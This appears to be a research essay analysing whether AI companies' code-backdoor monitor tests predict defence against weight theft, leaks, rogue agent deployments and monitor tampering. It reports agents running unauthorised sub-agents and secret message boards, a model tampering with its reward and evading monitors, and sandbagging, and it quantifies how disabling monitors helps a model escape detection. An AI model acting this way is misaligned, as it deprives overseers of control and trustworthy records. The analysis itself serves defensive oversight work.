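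METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This conclusion is about what agents could have done and doesn't estimate how many rogue deployments there were. It is also compatible with Anthropic's judgement in February that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage was very low, because METR's definition of a rogue deployment sets no minimum duration. A few agents that ran for one evening without permission could count as a rogue deployment for METR but not for Anthropic.

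Events at OpenAI that summer fit METR's distinction between starting unauthorised activity and keeping it going under investigation. The agents' message board lasted for weeks despite several warning signs, but the agents were poor at resisting an investigation. Once OpenAI began one in July, it linked them to the Hugging Face break-in within a day.

### How far to rely on METR's conclusion

METR did not need the companies' approval for its public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving any of that information for publication. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and left. If companies with weak safeguards were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is.

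METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledges that this was subjective. It also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conclusion applies equally to all four or mainly to those with the weakest monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits.

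The conclusion is also getting old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest measurements of public models. The length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown nearly fivefold since METR's study ended in mid-March. However, agents in March were limited mainly by their stealth and strategic judgement, and success at long software tasks is only indirect evidence about those.

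METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds some evidence about means. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data that Jurkovic and colleagues did not have. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. A company that depends on agents this much has strong reasons to give them more access and computing power, which could make a rogue deployment easier to start and harder to tell apart from authorised work.

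### The unlogged agent at Anthropic

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an episode on the company's sensitive computing cluster. An agent working for an employee whose AI use was not logged started sub-agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. The sub-agents ran without permission checks because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. This resembled a small rogue deployment, although apparently no agent planned one.

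The sub-agents had reduced safeguards and ran unmonitored, as Anthropic's definition of a rogue deployment requires. But the employee had asked for a task that involved starting agents, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to keep themselves running. It is less clear whether anyone had knowingly allowed agents to run without permission checks. METR's definition covers agents that run without human knowledge or permission, so whether it applies depends on how much the human has to know.

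Anthropic lists getting reduced safeguards among the challenges that make a rogue deployment difficult for a model. In this episode, people had already removed the safeguards, so the agents didn't need to be good at deception, want to escape or know about gaps in the monitoring. METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth is therefore little reassurance against deployments that start this way.

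Anthropic had partly anticipated this in April, when it thought Mythos Preview might start a rogue deployment as a shortcut. It had been reassured that the model probably wasn't inclined to start one, but it therefore downgraded that reason from moderate to weak. It added a separate moderate reason, which was that it had no evidence the model would use a rogue deployment to pursue other harms, especially over a long period. The cluster episode seems consistent with that judgement, but the sub-agent still did damage, apparently by mistake. A company that asks only whether a rogue agent would pursue a harmful aim will underestimate the risk of such accidents.

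The lack of any monitoring record of the sub-agents also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's broader case for low risk. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the most important claim in the August report is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. If that is true, misbehaviour should usually be visible, so Anthropic can treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. This reasoning works only where monitors are running, so it doesn't cover agents whose activity nobody recorded, even if those agents are bad at hiding what they do.

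Staff found the sub-agents only through the damage, so there may have been similar episodes that did no visible damage. If, for example, one in ten episodes involving such sub-agents breaks something that staff notice, finding one would suggest about ten in all, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty.

We would have learned little about this episode from a good score on a code-backdoor test, because nobody had tried to hide the old instruction to skip permission checks.

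Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks. When the August report came out, the company's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on the most sensitive clusters. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures address the cause of the cluster episode more directly than a better code reviewer would.

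### Noticing the missing chips

Rogue agents need computing power, so staff might notice them without reading anything they write. Anthropic described this defence in February. Chips that can run AI models are extremely valuable, and many employees do work that could lead them to notice and investigate unwanted use of the chips. A moderate number might notice if a client with special privileges sent many unwanted requests. Anthropic still rated the defence as weak and did not explain why.

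One likely reason is the size of the company's computing operations. Take the invented two-terabyte model again, and suppose each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. A rogue copy would need at least ten chips to hold the weights, or three if it stored each weight in four bits instead of 16. If the company had 100,000 chips and 1% of them were idle or under repair on a typical day, ten more would barely change the total of 1,000 out of use. Staff would probably notice only if somebody needed those particular chips.

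A client is even harder to notice, because it has no chips of its own and its requests arrive alongside everyone else's. At the ratio OpenAI reported for August, an organisation of 1,000 people would have 3,100 agent workdays each day. Ten rogue agents working around the clock would add another 30, or about 1%. Normal daily variation could easily be larger than that, and the percentage would shrink as authorised use grew.

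Unauthorised agents may also use computing power that the company has assigned to an authorised task. In the cluster episode, the sub-agents presumably ran as part of the employee's own work, so a colleague looking for chips with no known user might have found nothing unusual.

The defence Anthropic described also depends on people noticing something while doing other work. In February, the company recognised that this informal oversight needs enough people, writing that its risk assessment could come into doubt if it used a new model in a setting where one of the eight pathways clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of the model's behaviour. Fewer people may now be looking closely. In February, a human had to review code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, but Mowshowitz infers from the August report that humans no longer do most of the company's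 internal code reviews.

An automatic inventory would depend less on chance. It could match each running job and privileged client to an employee who had recently confirmed it, so ten unexplained chips would stand out no matter how many the company owned. To catch something like the cluster episode, the inventory would also have to show the employee how many sub-agents were running and what they could do without asking for approval.

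Anthropic has begun to make both forms of rogue deployment harder to start. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic has since cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights, which makes it harder to start a complete copy. It now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which should make it harder to set up an unauthorised client. It also records more of what happens on its machines, so staff can see unexpected activity as it occurs. Anthropic made these changes after it rated the defence in February, so the defence may now be stronger than it was rated.

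## What changes when the monitoring itself is the target?

Better records of agents' actions help staff only while the recording works. In a code-backdoor test, the AI can try to write a flaw that the monitor overlooks, but it cannot stop the monitor from reading the program. An agent inside a company may be able to disable the monitor, alter it or cut off its input. If it succeeds, the monitor's test score no longer shows how well the monitor will detect what the agent does.

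Tampering is a different kind of threat from the others because a monitor that isn't running can't detect any of them. A monitor that is bad at detecting copied files may still be good at detecting backdoors.

Tampering could also distort the evidence about whether models attempt harm. In its April risk update, Anthropic separately assessed the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Monitoring makes success less likely, but it is also one of the main ways staff learn of attempts, so a model that had interfered with the monitors could look well behaved.

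Monitoring is also a fallback in case the tests are misleading. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is concerned about models recognising when they are being tested. The company therefore wants some arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, and gives monitoring in real use as an example. A model that could both recognise tests and disable monitors would undermine the argument based on tests as well as the fallback.

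### What tampering does to a catch rate

Take the earlier fifteen-step attempt, which an intact monitor would stop 79% of the time. Suppose the model first tries to tamper with the monitor. Staff catch the tampering 20% of the time, which ends the whole attempt. If they miss it, the tampering works half the time, and then nothing stops the model. The other half of the time it fails, and the monitor still has its 79% chance. All these numbers are invented. The chance of stopping the model is:

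0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.516, or about 52%

The model's chance of getting away with it has risen from 21% to 48%. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Tampering caught | Uncaught tampering works | Intact monitor stops the attempt | Chance of stopping the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 79% | 52% |
| Perfect monitor | 20% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Tampering easier to catch | 60% | 50% | 79% | 76% |
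| Tampering harder to carry out | 20% | 10% | 79% | 77% |

Even a monitor that never missed anything would stop the model only 60% of the time, because the model can still remove it. The company would gain more by protecting the mediocre monitor it already has. In the starting case, staff would have to catch tampering about 65% of the time for it to give the model no advantage.

A code-backdoor test measures how well a working monitor reads one program, so it gives at most a rough estimate of the 79%. It does not measure the other two numbers, which depend on who can change the monitoring and whether anyone would notice a change.

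Tampering with the monitor does more damage when a company relies on catching at least one of several attempts, as Anthropic does for most reversible threats. If a model makes three attempts and the monitor has an independent 79% chance of stopping each, all three get through less than 1% of the time. If the model tampers with the monitor first, at the starting odds, all three get through about 40% of the time, unless somebody notices in the meantime that the monitor has stopped working.

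### What companies disclose about their monitoring

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal setting where its models worked, and that it had not evaluated the monitors end to end. It had also made only a modest effort to check how reliably employees reported bad behaviour. Such reports would be valuable after tampering because they don't depend on the automatic monitors.

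In April, Anthropic disclosed errors in several of its processes, including monitoring. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Three days after publication, it clarified that it had stress-tested only one key component of the system that monitors training.

Coverage was broader by August. In February, the main monitor had read at least 10% of the prompts that most employees gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The August report describes two monitors, one that reads only what the model writes and one that also reads the material the model was given. For most employees, the first covered all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, and 5% of those tools' other output that showed signs of tool use. According to the blog post *Anthropic's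 August 2026 Risk Report*, about half of the text from common agent tools reached the second at some point.

The August report also gives test results for the monitors and for the filtering of their alarms. Mowshowitz calls the monitors' results mostly excellent. The filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. He thinks this would probably be acceptable if the losses were random, because enough genuine alarms would still reach a human. It would be much worse if a model could predict which alarms the filter discards.

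Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring left out some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and that there were simple ways to disable it. The company removed the details from the public version to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible, but without those details most outsiders cannot estimate how often tampering would work.

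Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not name these weaknesses when Anthropic asked, and neither had Mythos Preview. This is reassuring only if the models answered as well as they could. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would weaken Anthropic's confidence that the models cannot exploit the gaps.

A METR employee who tested Anthropic's system found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz came to see this as less reassuring than it sounds, because it means Anthropic had already found worse ones. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could subvert the monitoring, and it also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production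 safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Accidental gaps and deliberate tampering

Most of the monitoring failures that companies have described in detail were accidents. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-misuse safeguard for its contractors was meant only for employees. In the cluster episode, nobody had arranged for the sub-agents to escape monitoring. Anthropic also admitted in August that it had generally reviewed its evaluation records after the fact, and only a sample of them.

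A gap in monitoring can come from an accident or from tampering, and the cause affects what staff can infer from the activity they still see. Suppose monitors cover 80% of a day's activity and find four serious incidents. If the other 20% is missing by chance, staff can expect about one more incident there. If an agent chose what went missing, staff can infer almost nothing about the missing part from those four incidents, because the agent would have saved its misbehaviour for that part.

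Accidents are evidence of how long tampering might go unnoticed. If a safeguard and its log can be off for eleven months without anyone realising, a company should not assume it would discover a deliberate shutdown within days. The comparison is imperfect because the contractor safeguard was aimed at human misuse, and staff may check the monitoring of agents more often. Still, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic said the discovery made it think other unknown problems were more likely.

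Some of the evidence about deliberate tampering comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, which scores its work during training. It also repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its public models, none of which misbehaved to the same degree. Another AI simulated the results of every action, so the experiment shows what the model was willing to try, not whether it would have succeeded against real monitoring.

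The model was pursuing a high score, and the monitoring was in its way. Deliberate tampering therefore doesn't require hostility towards the company or a long-term plan. The August risk report describes an experiment with a similar model, which was more likely to cheat if it detected that something was grading its work. According to Mowshowitz, when researchers told this model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override its monitor.

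Training can also weaken a monitor that nobody has tampered with. If a company penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to get caught less often. Anthropic modified one of its new monitors for use in training to avoid rewarding evasion. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, partly because it had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, and rebuilt the system during the freeze. A monitor weakened by training would still run on all the traffic it was supposed to cover, so coverage figures would not reveal the problem.

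### Protecting the monitors

A company can make tampering less likely to succeed by keeping control of the monitoring separate from agents' work. An agent that writes research code does not need permission to change what the monitors read or where they send their alarms. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. But Anthropic also thought the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the risk pathways, so the company could not rely on limited access alone.

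This separation becomes harder to maintain as agents take on more of the company's work. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models are becoming part of security monitoring and code review. An agent that helps maintain a monitor needs some access to it. A company could still require a person to approve each change from an account that no agent can control.

Records that agents cannot alter let staff find out later what happened, though they don't prevent tampering. In principle, agents' actions go into a store that accepts new entries but does not let agents edit or delete old ones. The store also has to be independent of the monitor, so that one fault does not remove both. Anthropic could investigate the contractor failure because it still had the conversations, but it had no such record of the cluster episode.

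In a second case, Anthropic could correct an incomplete review only because it had kept the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a retrospective review found three cases of models hacking real systems but missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

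Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI search them for problems. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing this and its other planned safeguards.

A company can detect tampering sooner than it would by searching old records if it sets an alarm for when expected reports stop. If a monitor normally confirms every minute that it is running, someone should investigate after a few minutes of silence. The alarm has to run on a separate system because a disabled monitor may not report its own failure. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to have its best people and Model 2 look for ways to turn the monitors off until they can no longer find one that avoids setting off a loud alarm.

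A monitor can be running and still fail to recognise anything, so staff also need to send it test cases. Suppose they insert one staged attack an hour into the ordinary traffic, and a healthy monitor flags 80% of them. It has a 0.8% chance of missing any particular three in a row, so three straight misses would be a good reason to inspect it. A healthy monitor would trigger an inspection by chance about once a week, which is a small amount of extra work for detecting most complete failures within a few hours.

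An alarm that goes off when reports stop would not have caught the contractor failure, because there had never been any reports from that traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards. To catch this kind of gap, a company needs to list everything that should be monitored and regularly compare that list with what the monitors actually receive.

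## Does success against one threat predict success against another?

A company cannot safely stage every kind of harm, so it may have to judge its defences against one threat by how well they worked against another. Code-backdoor results are the easiest to collect. If they also applied to stolen weights, leaked secrets, rogue agents and disabled monitors, a company could learn about all five threats from one test.

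### The case for carry-over

To hide any kind of harm, a model has to make a plan without writing it where a monitor can read it, keep it secret during its assigned work, and act only when it has a good chance of success. Anthropic calls these abilities opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. A model that lacks them should fail to hide a theft for much the same reasons it fails to hide a bug.

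Anthropic relied on this reasoning in April. It thought Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in the risk pathways if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing, so any reassurance about the model's abilities had to come from limits on what it could do covertly and reliably. In August, Anthropic again argued that its models, now Mythos 5 and Model 2, were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

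Different kinds of misbehaviour may also have a common cause inside a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on examples of cheating at tasks made both more deceptive about their use of tools and more willing to sabotage oversight. GPT-4o also invented facts more often, but o3-mini did not. The researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that is highly active in conversations where one character deceives another. Strengthening it was the second most effective way they found to make the model deceptive about its use of tools.

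The company's defences also give reasons to expect success against one threat to carry over to another. The same monitors check an agent's work whatever harm it attempts. If they catch a model planting a backdoor, staff can search for other misbehaviour and stop using the model. A backdoor can also be the first step towards another harm, such as theft, so a reviewer who catches the backdoor may prevent that harm too.

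### One covert skill or several?

Anthropic's tests suggest that the skills a model needs to act covertly do not always improve together. In one test that asked models to complete a hidden side task, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never did. In another test of the same kind, it did about as well as its predecessors. It was worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation and at taking an action at a chosen low rate, which a model might do to avoid showing the behaviour in testing.

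Results did not transfer reliably even between the two side-task tests. When Anthropic told the model to act only if it was confident of success, its success rate per attempt rose to about 35% in one test and fell in the other. The 35% comes from a single task, so it may be a coincidence. Still, if the same instruction helps in one test of hidden work and hurts in another, a code test is an uncertain guide to how well a model would hide a theft. Anthropic acknowledged that none of its tests directly covered the tasks in its pathways, such as covertly copying weights, and that this limited how well it could predict how often a model would succeed at them.

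METR has questioned the reasoning about covertness in two reviews. In 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly agreed, but found it unclear which tasks counted as complex. METR suggested stating how long a task had to be before the model could no longer hide what it was doing.

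METR also warned that the claim did not cover simple reasoning. Training might have taught the model to leave a misaligned aim out of its written reasoning out of habit, without planning to. METR did not think this created a significant risk of sabotage with Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

This objection affects whether results carry over from one threat to another, because some threats require much less reasoning than others. Planting a flaw that later models will find and people will overlook is a hard problem, while sending a research result to the wrong person may require no reasoning at all. A model's failure to hide the flaw would therefore be weak evidence that it could not hide the leak. The opposite inference is safer, because a model that cannot hide even a simple act probably cannot hide a complicated one.

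By 2026, METR was less sure about covertness. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, and that the model's limits made ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards. But it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model very probably could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It thought the model might recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

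Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning, so the model was apparently not hiding useful information in its wording. Anthropic expected this to hold for other kinds of task, because mathematics should be among the subjects where hidden reasoning helps most. METR doubted this inference and suggested that a model deciding whether to cheat or give up might gain more from hidden reasoning, because it could cheat without alerting a monitor.

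METR also objected to the lack of testable claims about which abilities sabotage requires, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its report in March. Such claims would also help in judging whether results carry over from one threat to another, since a backdoor result is more relevant to a theft if both need the same abilities.

A model's danger also depends on more than its covert skill. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as very capable at cybersecurity but still poor at subtlety. A backdoor test of such a model might produce a high catch rate because its planted flaws were easy to notice. The same model might break into a server so quickly that it didn't need to be subtle. The catch rate, though accurate for backdoors, would then be misleading about network intrusion.

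### The same monitor, different normal activity

A monitor that follows an agent has to judge many permitted actions together rather than one finished program, and sometimes the harmful output contains no code. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code and others in which they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A reviewer could find the changed code by reading it, but would have to read the transcript and judge it again to find a wrong label.

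Success depends as much on the honest activity around the harm as on the harm itself. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores follow one bell curve for honest programs and another, equally wide, for flawed ones. When its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest programs, it catches 80% of flawed ones. A company then uses the monitor on file transfers. Harmful transfers get the same scores as flawed programs did, but honest transfers score higher than honest programs did, because staff and agents have many legitimate reasons to move large files. The table gives this increase in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve.

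| How much more suspicious honest transfers look | False alarms at the old threshold | Catch rate with false alarms back at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1% | 80% |
| One standard deviation | 9% | 44% |
| Two standard deviations | 37% | 12% |

The monitor is equally good at recognising harm in every row. To keep false alarms manageable, the company has to raise the threshold, and the monitor then misses more harmful transfers. But if agents almost never have a reason to change the monitoring settings, a company could flag every attempt and have few false alarms.

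Anthropic expected its own monitors to work better against some threats than others. In April, its best guess was that they would flag most records of harmful work by coding agents, except for strategic sandbagging. It also expected the monitoring to produce evidence of egregious misbehaviour for most pathways, but it excluded threats that need no malicious code, such as sending a confidential result in a message. In Anthropic's tests, the same monitors caught nearly everything in some sets of examples and considerably less in others.

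A change that improves a monitor against one threat may not help against others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, simulated four broad kinds of harm, with 100 cases of each. They counted a failure when a model completed the harmful task and the monitor missed it. In one experiment, they told the monitor that the model it was watching, Qwen3.5-27B, was especially prone to deception and persuasion.

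With this information, the failure rate fell from 48% to 37% when the model attacked competing agents, and from 22% to 17% when several agents worked together to get round restrictions. But the average over all four kinds of harm fell only from 32% to 30%, so the failure rate for the other two, hidden aims and unauthorised changes to the model itself, must have risen by around four percentage points on average. With 100 cases of each kind, chance could explain changes of this size, but there is no sign that the improvement spread from the first two kinds of harm to the others.

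The value of a good monitor also depends on the other defences. Suppose one company's monitor catches 80% of harmful attempts and another's catches 40%. If nothing else can stop a leaked message, the companies stop 80% and 40% of leaks. But if traffic limits independently stop 95% of the weight thefts that the monitors miss, the companies stop 99% and 97% of thefts. Knowing which company did better on a backdoor test would therefore reveal very little about which one was safer from weight theft.

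### What staff do after a catch

Anthropic argues that catching a small share of backdoor attempts would be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones. That search is of limited help against other threats. For example, staff who search the codebase for more planted flaws will not find a research result that the model sent to an outsider.

The argument is much stronger if staff respond to the model as well as to the flaw. Suppose a model attempts one leak, which no monitor can detect, and several backdoors, in random order. The monitor has a 60% chance of catching each backdoor attempt. If staff withdraw the model at the first catch, they prevent the leak whenever that catch comes before the leak attempt.

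| Backdoor attempts besides the leak | Leak prevented if staff always withdraw the model | Leak prevented if staff withdraw it after half of catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 72% | 51% |

A company could therefore have a good chance of preventing a harm that its monitors cannot detect, as long as the model also attempts harms that they can detect. If staff only remove the flaws and keep using the model, the chance of preventing the undetectable harm is zero in every row.

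Whether a model would attempt several kinds of harm depends on how its misalignment works. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues roughly the same bad aim in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. A coherently misaligned model that plants a backdoor is probably dangerous wherever the company uses it, so catching it once justifies a general alarm. With context-dependent misalignment, an unusual prompt in a coding task might trigger the backdoor, while a different prompt might trigger a leak in a model that never works on code. Catches in one setting would then be too rare to protect the other.

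Staff may also fail to draw the right conclusion. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' secret message board in June but let the test continue. At Anthropic, staff who discover strange behaviour report it on Slack and then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. The company said in April that it was more likely to assemble a team for major problems, such as widespread cheating, than for rare failures with no clear path to a serious incident. It expected its investigations to identify blatant misalignment but not always subtler forms, and it had not evaluated how well the investigations worked.

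A code-backdoor test ends before any of this happens. It provides only the 60% figure in the calculation, and doesn't show how many kinds of harm a model would attempt or what staff would do after catching an attempt.

### A backdoor as a way in

A backdoor is mainly a means to other harms, so catching one also reduces the risk of theft, rogue deployment and tampering. How much depends on how often those harms start with a backdoor. If 30% of attempts to steal the weights started with one and a reviewer caught 80% of those backdoors, the reviewer would stop 24% of the attempts. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 30%, and fewer if a model whose backdoor was caught could try another method.

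In the 2026 incidents, agents mostly took advantage of credentials they already had, existing software flaws, a weak sandbox, and permission checks that old instructions had switched off. A better reviewer of new code would not have prevented any of these.

Agents tried to get harmful code accepted at Hugging Face and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. In both cases they targeted outsiders' code, so a reviewer checking changes to the developer's own codebase would not have seen the attempts.

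In April, Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview ever inserted a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to get around a technical obstacle in some other task. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would try to hide the vulnerability. A reviewer might therefore find it more easily than the flaws in a backdoor test, where the model is trying to deceive the reviewer. When a threat begins with such a vulnerability, the test could underestimate how much protection code review provides.

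### Misbehaviours that move separately

Recent comparisons between models often show more mixed results than we would expect if a single tendency caused all misbehaviour. In that case, a model that improved in one respect would usually improve in the others.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, but better at completing hidden side tasks when told to. METR recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models, so the true difference could be smaller. In a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice the rate of Opus 4.5.

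By almost every measure, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released. But when an outside partner gave an early version a research project in which small acts of sabotage had already begun, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. Anthropic later changed the training, so the released version may behave differently.

In another Anthropic experiment, researchers suppressed the signals inside Mythos Preview that relate to being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Awareness of being tested may therefore distort results for some kinds of harm more than for others.

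These comparisons are about how often models misbehave, which a code-backdoor test does not measure. They are relevant because a company might trust a model with secrets or security settings because of its good record in coding.

Huang and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They tested 13 models on 13 traits, grouped into motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three group averages to give each model one score. The correlation between these scores and how often the models failed in the simulated scenarios was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is no straight-line relationship and 1 is a perfect one. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, but even the lower end suggests that some models are riskier than others across many situations.

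The score was worse at predicting failures in particular scenarios. Across all combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which means that knowing the score reduces the typical prediction error by about 18%, compared with 46% for a correlation of 0.84. The researchers had also built each scenario's score from the traits most relevant to that scenario. A company that used a backdoor result to predict weight theft would be relying on a test designed for a different harm, so its predictions would probably be worse.

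Average scores also differed widely between traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, which includes recognising that someone is monitoring them, but only 0.21 for sabotage of controls and 0.18 for sandbagging. The scores come from different tests, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.21 can't be interpreted precisely. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of monitoring and seldom acted against it, while Gemini 3 Pro acted against it much more often. This contrast shows that how well a model recognises monitoring is a poor guide to whether it will interfere with it.

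### A precedent from computer security

Computer security researchers measured something similar in 1998, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a comparison of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network or computer for signs of an attack. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) describes how researchers generated artificial traffic resembling that of a government site with hundreds of users, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups received seven weeks of data to prepare their detectors, then ran them on two further weeks without knowing where the attacks were.

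The attacks fell into four classes. Probes scan a network for weaknesses. Denial-of-service attacks overload a machine or make it crash. Remote-to-local attacks give an outsider access to an account on a machine, and user-to-root attacks give an ordinary user full control of it.

At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks of known types, depending on the class. But they missed roughly half of the remote-to-local and denial-of-service attacks of new types, which appeared only in the final two weeks. A detector's success against known attacks in one class therefore did not reliably predict its success against another class, or even against new attacks in the same class.

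McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that the evaluation's organisers had not shown that their artificial traffic would set off false alarms as real traffic does. The detection rates at ten false alarms a day might therefore have been quite different on a real network. He also objected that the four classes grouped attacks by the attacker's goal. This did little to explain why a detector had succeeded or failed, because two attacks with the same goal can leave completely different traces.

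The same objection applies to the threat categories that AI companies use. "Weight exfiltration" describes an outcome, and a model might pursue it through a code change, a stolen password or a slow series of uploads. A backdoor result may be good evidence about the code change but no evidence about the uploads. The similarity of two attacks' traces is a better basis for predicting whether success carries over than the name of the harm.

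The comparison with 1998 has limits. Many detectors at the time searched for patterns that people had written down from earlier attacks, so new attacks were especially hard for them to catch. A language model used as a monitor can recognise an attack it has never seen, particularly if the agent explains its plan in its reasoning, so success against one threat should carry over to another more easily today. But the 1998 attacks were automated scripts that could not adapt to the detectors, whereas an AI agent can change its approach when something fails. The detectors also worked with one network's traffic and its computers' records, while evidence of the five threats here may be in code, messages, access logs or chip usage.

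Anthropic has had a similar experience testing its alignment audits against new kinds of misbehaviour. In these exercises, researchers deliberately make models misaligned to see whether the audits detect them. METR warned in 2025 that success in the exercises was weak evidence about subtler cases, because the bad behaviours had been common and easy to trigger. As of April 2026, the audits had detected misaligned models in every exercise except the most recent, where they missed a model that planted bugs only under narrow conditions. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the bugs, so the failure of one safeguard did not predict the failure of the other.

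### Which parts of a backdoor result carry over?

A code-backdoor result carries over best to threats that are carried out through the same kind of code and checked by the same reviewer. Poor results may be more informative than good ones. A monitor that misses obvious flaws in forty lines of code is unlikely to catch a subtle scheme carried out over several days, although a separate alarm might still detect a file transfer that lasts 44 hours.

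| Part of the result | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's ability to find harmful code | Well, for code changes that would expose the weights, start unauthorised agents or weaken the monitors | The reviewer reads the same kind of material |
| The monitor's ability to recognise a plan that the model states openly, if the test included its reasoning | Well, wherever the monitor can read the reasoning | The model describes the harm in plain language |
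| The model's failure to hide its flaws | Weakly | Covert skills overlap, but some harms need far less planning |
| The ranking of one monitor above another | Weakly | A better reader of code may be a better reader of other records, but normal activity differs |
| The chance of catching a model that makes repeated attempts | Weakly | The model may attempt only one kind of harm, and staff may keep using it after a catch |
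| The exact catch rate and false-alarm rate | Not at all | Both depend on what honest activity looks like for each threat |
| The share of harm that the monitor prevents | Not at all | Coverage, other defences and the time left to respond differ by threat |

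## What would a test of the missing threats need?

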